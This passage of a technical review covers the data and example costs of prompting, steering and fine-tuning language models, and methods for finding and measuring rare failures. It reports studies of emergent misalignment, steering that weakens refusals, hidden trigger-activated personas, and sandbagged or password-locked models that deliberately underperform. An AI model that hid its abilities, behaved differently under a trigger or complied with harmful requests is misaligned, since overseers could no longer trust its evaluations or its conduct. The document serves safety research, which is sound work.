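Most of these models had nearly finished learning the task before they became misaligned, and the later examples mainly added the side effect. These counts are not safe limits because they vary more than fourfold, they differ by a factor of two between two runs of the same model, and a small amount of misalignment might not have reached statistical significance. A run planned for 1,000 examples might also use a different learning rate.

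Side effects come partly from training the model harder than the task requires. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance, while its misalignment fell by 76.5%. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell.

Tuning helps less when the training data are closer to the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the task performance. This result is consistent with entanglement, but some of the test questions were about safety and harm, so the test partly measured the trained task itself.

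Surface features of the data can matter as much as its size. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the prompt format in three datasets, which greatly affected how much misalignment resulted. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this result no longer held after the researchers evened out a superficial difference between the datasets. A learning curve from one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to another of the same size.

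### What steering changes besides its target

In principle, a steering vector with little noise and a well-chosen strength should leave only entanglement. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, come closest to measuring what remains. They used five methods to steer three models towards less refusal, less hallucination or less bias, and tested the steered models on nine areas of safety-relevant behaviour. Their entanglement score is

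√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all the tests outside the target area. It counts improvements as well as losses, so it measures how much else changed and not how much harm was done.

The researchers normally rejected any combination of steering layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this rule, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but the entanglement score often more than doubled. Much of the score can therefore come from steering too strongly or at a badly chosen layer.

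Even with the rule, other behaviours changed. Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement moved by more than 10 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and by about five on the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than two points on all three, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. Siu and colleagues did not vary the number of examples. Some of the remaining change could be noise, but noise would not explain why social behaviours were consistently more affected than reasoning.

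One steering target was to make models rely on the text they were given, which includes admitting uncertainty by declining to answer when the text lacks the answer. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards this also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, more biased and less accurate on moral questions.

Steering can also cause broad misbehaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and computed the average change in their activations over 6,000 coding prompts. They added this change to the original models' activations as a steering vector. On a test of harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to none of the requests without steering and to 23% with steering. The fine-tuned model did so for 20%. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect.

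This test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while the original experiments on emergent misalignment asked ordinary questions and got malicious answers. Cao and colleagues therefore show mainly that the vector weakens refusals. Producing the vector also required a fully fine-tuned model, but broad effects can arise from less data. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on single examples to make a model write vulnerable code, and the vectors also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions.

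In a separate test of steering strength, harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. Only four of the model's 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent enough to count, so the drop to zero did not mean the model had become safe again. When a side effect disappears at high strength, the model may no longer be able to write coherently.

### Steering during training or afterwards

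Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. From the trait's name and a description, a language model writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions likely to reveal it. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations on the two sets of answers. Generating more examples takes only computing time, so noise is easy to reduce. The remaining causes of side effects are strength and entanglement.

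A developer can subtract the vector for an unwanted trait while the model is running, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The second method is called preventative steering. Because the vector already supplies the trait during fine-tuning, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 recent facts, each phrased in 20 ways. This raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then set each approach to the strength that returned hallucination to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering but only 37% with subtraction. Subtraction also badly damaged scores on the MMLU exam, which preventative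 steering preserved.

A good exam score does not rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination and tested how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table compares training without the vector to training with it at the highest strength.

| Model | Harmful compliance without vector | With vector | Answers still showing hallucination, with vector |
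|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

The vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, probably because the training data had eroded the models' refusals and the vector counteracted this. A sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On the larger Qwen model, harmful compliance did not change on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on another, and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues may have reduced hallucination so much less than Chen and Arditi because they steered only one layer instead of all of them.

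### Comparing methods at equal side effects

Chen and Arditi held the intended effect constant and compared the damage. A developer with a fixed limit on damage instead needs to hold the damage constant and compare reliability. This means testing each method at several strengths for each amount of data, discarding the settings that cause damage above the limit, and keeping the most reliable of the rest.

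The figures below are invented, and the behaviour being controlled is admitting uncertainty. Each cell gives reliability, then the loss of correct answers in percentage points. The examples are contrastive pairs for steering and prompt-completion pairs for fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, strength means the number of training steps.

| Method | Low strength | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
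| Steering, 10 pairs | 35%, 4 | 55%, 12 | 58%, 30 |
| Steering, 100 pairs | 40%, 2 | 62%, 5 | 72%, 13 |
| Steering, 1,000 pairs | 41%, 2 | 64%, 5 | 74%, 12 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 pairs | 45%, 4 | 70%, 9 | 80%, 16 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 pairs | 60%, 4 | 78%, 8 | 90%, 14 |

At high strength, fine-tuning looks better with either 100 or 1,000 pairs. If the developer can accept a loss of only five points, steering is better with 100 pairs, at 62% against 45%, and slightly better with 1,000, at 64% against 60%. With a limit of ten points, fine-tuning is better again. A developer can't choose between the methods using a study that reports only one setting for each, because a method that exceeds the limit at its published strength might do well at a lower one.

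The same table helps identify the cause of the damage. At medium strength, going from 10 to 100 contrastive pairs cuts the loss from 12 points to 5, so most of the loss at 10 pairs came from noise. Going to 1,000 pairs doesn't reduce the loss further. Lowering the strength would reduce the remaining 5 points, but it would also reduce reliability, as we would expect from entanglement.

### Steering only when needed

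Conditional steering is meant to protect ordinary answers by steering only on the inputs that need it. A gate controls whether to apply the vector, based on the prompt's activations. Siu and colleagues tested a gate without their usual limit on steering strength. For refusal, it kept the full effect of strong steering with about as little entanglement as steering under the limit. It worked badly for bias because the prompts that needed steering looked too much like ordinary ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering against hallucination weakened refusals even with the gate.

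The gate also needs data. AlphaSteer, a method from 2025, learns to produce a vector close to zero for ordinary prompts and uses 12,000 of them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, instead learn what the prompts that need steering have in common. Their gate finds a few directions along which these prompts' activations vary most, and computes

s = |part of (h − m) along those directions|² / |h − m|²

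where h is the new prompt's activation and m is the average for prompts that need steering. The higher s is, the more strongly the program steers. By default, the gate also learns from ordinary prompts how high s should be.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. BiPO, the preference-trained vector described earlier, steers on every prompt.

| Method | Attacks resisted | Harmless requests answered | School mathematics |
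|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49% | 92.8% | 87% |
| BiPO | 99% | 8.4% | 16% |
| AlphaSteer, 12,000 ordinary prompts | 91% | 88.0% | 91% |
| AlphaSteer, 2,000 | – | 60.0% | 87% |
| FineSteer, full set | 98% | 90.6% | 89% |
| FineSteer, 2,000 | – | 89.9% | 92% |

If a developer accepts a loss of at most five points on harmless requests, FineSteer and the full AlphaSteer both qualify. BiPO resists the most attacks, but at this strength it loses far more than five points. AlphaSteer also exceeds the limit when it has only 2,000 ordinary prompts. More data can therefore fix a gate's side effect if the data comes from the inputs the developer wants to leave alone. These prompts need no written answers, but they still count as examples.

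A gate for admitting uncertainty would probably be harder to build, because a question the model can't answer may look just like one it can, while attacks often look different from ordinary requests. The gate would have to detect whether the model can answer, and the developer would have to label which questions each model can answer.

*STR* (2026) reduces side effects by training on the behaviours the developer wants to preserve. This too takes extra examples, and it protects only the behaviours the developer thought to include.

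### Mixing in ordinary data

The equivalent for fine-tuning is to add ordinary examples to the training set, or to train on them afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested both methods with insecure code. They mixed it with ordinary conversations in different proportions and asked the usual questions about unrelated topics. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the training data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%, which suggests that the ordinary examples had mostly taught the model to limit its misaligned answers to prompts resembling the insecure code data.

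Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues took models already trained on insecure code and trained them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misalignment fell as the number of conversations rose. After 10,000, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0.41% with the Python instruction, about ten times its rate without it.

A small number of bad examples can create a hidden side effect. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 that gave personal details matching Adolf Hitler's biography, in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then added an instruction during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This cut the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs, but when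 the same instruction appeared in a later prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

Preventative steering works similarly but uses a vector instead of the instruction, so it might leave a similar hidden trait. A developer who uses any of these remedies should test the model on prompts that resemble the training data as well as on ordinary prompts.

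## Finding, training on and checking for rare behaviours

Most of the examples so far were easy to get because a person or a model wrote them on request. For a rare behaviour, the developer may have to find examples first, and must later show that the intervention worked even though the behaviour hardly ever occurs. Both jobs can take far more work than preparing the examples the method learns from.

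Suppose a model usually admits uncertainty, but in one conversation in 10,000 it confidently states a wrong dose for a medicine. The developer wants to collect these conversations, correct the answers and use them to stop the behaviour.

### Finding examples

If a behaviour occurs with probability p, finding n natural examples takes n/p conversations on average. If p is one in 10,000, finding a hundred examples takes a million conversations, give or take about 100,000. Finding a single example is less predictable. After 10,000 conversations, a developer still has a 37% chance of having found none, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

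As a behaviour gets rarer, the number of conversations needed to find natural examples rises much faster than the number of examples a method needs. In the worked example based on Bigelow and colleagues' formula, lowering the base rate from 2% to 0.1% tripled the number of demonstrations needed for 50% reliability, from 16 to 48. Finding 16 natural examples at 2% takes 800 conversations, while finding 48 at 0.1% takes 48,000, or 60 times as many.

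Nobody can read a million conversations, so a program has to screen them and a person then checks the ones it flags. Suppose the program wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. To confirm ten real examples, the person reads about 11 flagged conversations if the behaviour occurs in 1% of all conversations, and about 110 if it occurs in 0.01%.

### Checking that a behaviour is gone

After the intervention, the developer runs m test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − q)^m. To rule out a rate of q or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

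m ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The approximation works because log(0.05) is −3.00 and log(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials without a failure, and the rule gives 30,000. The developer needs 4.7/q trials in total to reach the same conclusion if one of them fails, and 6.3/q if two fail.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking 1,000 questions 30 times each gives 30,000 trials but covers only 1,000 questions. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained misbehaved mainly on prompts resembling their training data, and a test may include no such prompts. The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the developer needs 6/q trials. Finally, the rule assumes that the model stays the same, so a developer who fixes a failure needs a new set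 of trials.

A model can also fail the test when its true failure rate is below q. The chance of getting through 3/q trials without a failure is only 22% if the true rate is half of q, and 74% if it is a tenth of q.

A low failure rate per conversation can hide poor reliability where it matters. If only one conversation in 10,000 includes a question about a dose the model hasn't learned, the model can get every such question wrong and still fail in only one conversation in 10,000. Showing that a model fails on fewer than 10% of these questions takes 30 of them, and finding 30 in natural use takes 300,000 conversations.

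*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the study uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of failures over 100 million conversations is 1,000. A developer who wants less than one expected failure over V conversations has to show that the failure rate is below 1/V. That takes 3V trials, three times as many conversations as the model will have in use.

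### A formula for the total cost

These costs can be added up:

C = s·n/p + l·n·(1 + f/p) + T + u·V + k·3/q

The terms are the costs of finding, labelling, tuning, serving and checking, in that order. The cost of generating and screening one conversation is s, the cost of having a person read a flagged conversation and correct it if necessary is l, and the screening program's false-alarm rate is f. T is the cost of choosing settings, plus the cost of training for fine-tuning. V is the number of calls made once the model is in use, u is the cost the method adds to each call, and k is the cost of one test trial.

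The figures in the following calculation are invented. Prompting uses 10 demonstrations, steering 100 contrastive pairs and fine-tuning 1,000 prompt-completion pairs. f is one in 1,000. Screening costs $0.002 per conversation, labelling $0.50 and a test trial $0.01. Tuning costs $20 for prompting, $50 for steering and $500 for fine-tuning. The demonstrations add $0.002 to each call, steering adds $0.0002 and fine-tuning adds nothing. The developer wants to show a tenfold reduction, so q = p/10.

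| Base rate and method | Finding | Labelling | Tuning | Checking | Total with serving, 100,000 calls | Total with serving, 100 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, prompting | $2 | $6 | $20 | $30 | $258 | $200,058 |
| 1 in 100, steering | $20 | $55 | $50 | $30 | $175 | $20,155 |
| 1 in 100, fine-tuning | $200 | $550 | $500 | $30 | $1,280 | $1,280 |
| 1 in 10,000, prompting | $200 | $55 | $20 | $3,000 | $3,475 | $203,275 |
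| 1 in 10,000, steering | $2,000 | $550 | $50 | $3,000 | $5,620 | $25,600 |
| 1 in 10,000, fine-tuning | $20,000 | $5,500 | $500 | $3,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |

Each method is cheapest in at least one case. For the rarer behaviour, prompting is cheapest at 100,000 calls. At 100 million calls, steering is cheapest and fine-tuning costs only slightly more. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than prompting after about 13 million calls and cheaper than steering after about 117 million. The comparison assumes that all three methods reach the target, but the learning curves in earlier sections don't support that assumption.

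If the developer already had 100 conversations with the rarer behaviour, labelling them for steering would cost $50, less than 1% of the $5,620 total. An instruction with no examples would avoid the cost of finding and labelling them, but checking it would still cost $3,000. Tuning can also cost more than the table shows. Using 50 more natural examples to choose a steering strength would mean screening another 500,000 conversations, which would cost $1,000.

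### Making examples instead of waiting for them

The cost of finding examples falls sharply if a prompted model writes them, because the share of its attempts that are usable then replaces p. If half are usable, 1,000 examples take 2,000 attempts. Generating the attempts costs $4, and having a person read them all costs $1,000. For the behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the cost of fine-tuning at either volume falls from $29,000 to about $4,500, two-thirds of which is for checking.

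Another way is to search for inputs that make the model show the behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an investigator, a model that writes prompts for the model under study. The developer either specifies an exact string or describes a behaviour, and the investigator tries to write a single prompt that produces it.

Small changes to the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model complies with it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Phi-4 would comply with the original request about once in a million attempts, but with the most effective rewording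 19% of the time. A developer who wanted one example of compliance would need to sample about a million responses to the original request, but only about five to the reworded one.

Searching for a behaviour can find examples of it but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find cases too rare to matter and miss others that do matter. A developer therefore can't skip the 3/q trials just because an investigator searched and found nothing.

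### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues' own method reduces the work of checking by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query with a probability of 1% will usually pass a single trial, yet it is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that in many cases −log Q(n) falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Then −log Q(n) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18, so one query in 10,000 should exceed 0.56%. Another step gives about 2% for one query in 100,000. In practice, Jones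 and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Most of the tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the results for much larger sets. The table compares their errors with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

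| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. A minority must therefore have been very wrong. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

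Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model per query. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17, but the researchers had to sample at least 100 answers per query, or 100,000 answers for 1,000 queries. If a developer instead sampled one answer to each of 100,000 different queries and found no failures, that would already show a failure rate below three in 100,000. Forecasting is therefore most useful when the developer can calculate the probabilities directly, or when suitable queries are scarce.

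The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues used model-written queries for both and did not test what happens when the sources differ. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a forecast may be inaccurate if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in real use. It proposes training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, the method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and measures how well the test set predicts the highest scores in the deployment set. Forecasts for the trained models were much more accurate, with little or no loss of safety or performance. But random splits can prepare a model only for kinds of input that the original set contains.

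### Estimating very small probabilities

A developer can also estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to occur. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a phrase that triggers a failure appears in one natural input in a million, and the developer samples from a distribution where it appears in one in 100. Each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the developer draws 10,000 samples, about 100 will be failures, with a total weight of 0.01. Dividing that by 10,000 gives the correct probability, one in a million.

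*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, using transformers with one to four layers. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

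The importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely. Quadratic logit decomposition did not need such inputs. It split each recorded activation into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder, then combined every first part with every remainder. This turned 65,536 activations into more than four billion artificial ones, and the share of these that produced the token was the estimate of its probability. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

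Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it can fail completely when the triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

They also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate based on activations could in principle provide a training signal without any examples of the failure.

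Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton's original comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which a developer could not do. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates counted for more. A developer checking for a dangerous failure might reasonably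 prefer it, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Real failures usually involve more than one token, and a model may behave well many times before it fails. When Angell and colleagues chose the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

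To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they used a steering vector to make the model less safe. They sampled the steered model's answers and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a single request, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge. It also estimates the risk for one request at a time, so a developer still needs a representative set of requests.

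*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without a second, less safe model. It starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the partial answers by their activations or by a harmfulness score. It copies answers in groups with few members and drops some from groups with many, adjusting the answers' statistical weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Unlikely beginnings that could lead to the rare behaviour therefore get more continuations, and the estimate remains correct on average.

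In a test with a small story-writing model, a toxic continuation had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best settings needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, while grouping by the harmfulness score alone needed more than twice as many. With the best settings, the average estimate over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value. However, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability, even with 14,336 samples per run. A single run could therefore give a very misleading estimate.

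The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as failures. Methods that had concentrated on the original failures, including Angell and colleagues', then gave estimates about 60% too low. The new method's error was between 1% and 14%, depending on the settings. This problem is likely to arise in practice because developers often revise their definitions after seeing some failures.

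### Do manufactured examples transfer?

A model-written example may differ from the natural behaviour in ways that matter for training. A model told to give overconfident medical answers might exaggerate, or always use the same few phrases. Results in earlier sections were mixed. OpenAI's stories about well-behaved AIs hardly changed how its model behaved on autonomous tasks. Anthropic's model-written advice transferred well, but the test situations were themselves fictional.

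Angell and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that manufactured failures can resemble natural ones. For most requests, their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling. The estimates would usually have been too low if the steered model had rarely produced the original model's kinds of failure. However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no failure, so it provides little evidence about the rarest behaviours.

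The direct way to test manufactured examples is to train on them and check the result on natural ones. By the 3/q rule, 30 natural cases without a failure would show that the intervention fails on fewer than about 10% of such cases. If these cases occur in one in 10,000 conversations, finding 30 takes 300,000 conversations, while finding the 1,000 listed for fine-tuning in the cost table takes ten million. A developer with only a few natural examples should therefore probably save them for testing.

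For steering, a developer can also run a preliminary check that takes less work, by computing one vector from manufactured examples and another from natural ones, then comparing their directions. Noise keeps the cosine similarity below 1 even if the true directions are identical. In that case, the earlier formula with k = 25 gives a cosine of about 0.70 for vectors from 1,000 manufactured and 25 natural pairs. A value near 0.2 would suggest that the manufactured examples represent something else. A high value is encouraging but doesn't prove that the vector will control the natural behaviour.

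### Steering from a single success

Searching for a rare behaviour that the developer wants also produces many failures, which can be useful. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They recorded the activations during 15 attempts at each task and separated the successes from the failures.

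COAST uses a matrix instead of a single direction. For each group of attempts, it measures the variance λ of the activations along each direction, and builds a matrix that multiplies that direction by λ/(λ + 1/a²), where a is a setting. Directions with high variance pass through almost unchanged, and the others shrink. It then combines the two matrices into one, C, which keeps the directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. While the robot acts, the program replaces each activation h with

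(1 − β)·h + β·C·h

where β is the steering strength. The table shows results for the three simulated tasks with the fewest successes in one set of ten. The "steered" column gives the better of two versions of COAST, each tested on 30 new attempts.

| Task | Successes used | Failures used | Success rate before | Steered | Steered, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugs onto plates | 1 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
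| Mug into microwave | 2 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Two moka pots onto stove | 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The rise from 0.07 to 0.60 came from one success and 14 failures. With the success alone, the rate reached only 0.20, so most of the gain depended on the failures. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which used only successful attempts, reached 0.13. Fine-tuning that also learned from failures might have done better.

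The rates before steering match the success counts in the attempts used for fitting, so they probably come from those attempts. One success in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 32%, but 18 in 30 (60%) is well above that. The single success also provided more data than one labelled text would, because the researchers recorded activations many times during each attempt. Miao and colleagues give three successes as the minimum for their method, which makes the result with one more surprising.

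Choosing the settings took far more attempts than fitting the matrix. The full search covered 240 combinations per task, which would take 3,600 attempts at 15 per combination. A shortcut based on the geometry of the activations cut the search to 18 combinations and kept 92% of the best success rate, but testing those would still take 270 attempts, 18 times as many as the method learned from. Steering also made each prediction about 24% slower. Adding a plain vector was just as slow, so the delay came from steering itself rather than from the matrix.

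These successes were rare partly because the researchers had stopped training early, after 2,000 of 30,000 steps, to get a mixture of successes and failures. Fully trained models do very well on the same set of tasks. A success rate of one in 15 is also far higher than one in 10,000, at which finding a single success would take about 10,000 attempts.

Miao and colleagues also tried steering without any successful examples. They chose four other tasks that a model had failed in all 16 attempts, and suppressed the directions prominent in those failures. The best settings raised the success rate to 38% on one task, 12% on another and 6% on a third, while the fourth stayed at zero. With 16 attempts per setting, 6% is a single success, which could easily be luck after trying several settings. The 38% is six successes, which is harder to attribute to luck.

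## Behaviours that a model has been trained not to show

A behaviour can be rare by chance, or because training has suppressed it or tied it to a trigger. Two models can have the same base rate for these different reasons and need very different numbers of examples. Suppose two models each hedge on one in 1,000 unanswerable questions. Model A has a 0.1% chance of hedging on any such question. Model B's training penalised hedging except on medical questions, which make up one in 1,000, so it always hedges on those and almost never on the rest.

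Finding natural examples takes equally long for both models, but model B can need more demonstrations. With the values assumed earlier, Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives 48 demonstrations for model A to reach 50% reliability, and 191 for model B if its chance of hedging on a non-medical question is one in a million. Training may also have reduced the weight model B gives to demonstrations (γ in the formula). Halving γ raises model B's number to 764, and if γ is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

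Fine-tuning may be easier than the base rate suggests, because model B already hedges fluently on medical questions. A few prompt-completion pairs might be enough to extend this hedging to other topics. A learning curve measured on model A would then underestimate how many examples it takes to prompt model B and overestimate how many it takes to fine-tune it.

### Password-locked models

Researchers study suppressed abilities by building models known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with seven billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. They knew what full recovery would look like because they could see how well each model did with the password.

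On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single high-quality prompt-completion pair often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this took a few hundred pairs. Each exam answer trains the model on a single letter, far fewer tokens than a worked solution, and a few letters are consistent with many useless rules, such as choosing B more often. The MMLU model had also learned to answer badly even when its prompt included a correctly answered question, which corresponds to a low γ.

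The pairs did not have to cover every ability the model had been trained not to show. After training on 512 maths pairs from one topic or difficulty level, the model did about as well on the other topics or levels as if it had trained on all of them. The improvement usually carried over even when each kind of problem had its own password, although transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent.

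When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the answers, the locked models outperformed it but often fell far short of their performance with the password, however many pairs they trained on. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its examples, including the mistakes, so a perfect imitator of a model that is right 30% of the time is also right 30% of the time. The locked models probably did better than Llama 7B because its mistakes were too hard to imitate fully. For any target r above the best performance these pairs can produce, n\*(r, s) does not exist.

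Even correct examples may not restore full performance if the model can't imitate them well. In a task that required explaining errors in code, reference explanations never restored a locked model's full performance, but explanations from the model it had been trained to imitate restored nearly all of it.

### Comparing methods on locked models

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on harder-to-unlock models made by circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations that the hidden ability depends on. On multiple-choice questions, prompting restored the ability in both kinds of model and steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning restored it in the circuit-broken model.

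Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested these two kinds of model and added four newer models that were simply told to underperform. Their own method is a form of trained steering. It replaces the output z of selected attention heads with

g·z + u·(v·z)

where training sets the number g and the vectors u and v. Training starts with g and u at zero, which switches the heads off. The table shows accuracy, on MMLU for the first four rows. The demonstrations column uses five demonstrations in the prompt.

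| Model | Demonstrations | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, told to underperform | 16% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | 73% | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to underperform | 51% | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform | 20% | 74% | – | 77% |
| Mistral base, password-locked | 58% | 39% | 28% | 52% |
| Mistral instruct, password-locked | 51% | 21% | 18% | 52% |
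| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 27% | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 28% | 34% | 29% | 39% |

Prompting gave the most uneven results. Five demonstrations raised Qwen's accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. They also beat fine-tuning on both password-locked models, which seems to contradict the results of Greenblatt and colleagues. The likely reason is again that a multiple-choice answer carries little information. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of pairs for such questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues compared training sets as small as four pairs.

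Fine-tuning results also varied more between runs. On the password-locked base model, the standard deviation over five runs was 12 points for LoRA and 17 for full fine-tuning, compared with one point for trained steering. But trained steering needed 400 extra questions to choose the attention heads, and these should count towards its total number of examples. The researchers ran the questions under two conditions and selected heads whose activations became less closely coordinated with those of related heads when the model underperformed.

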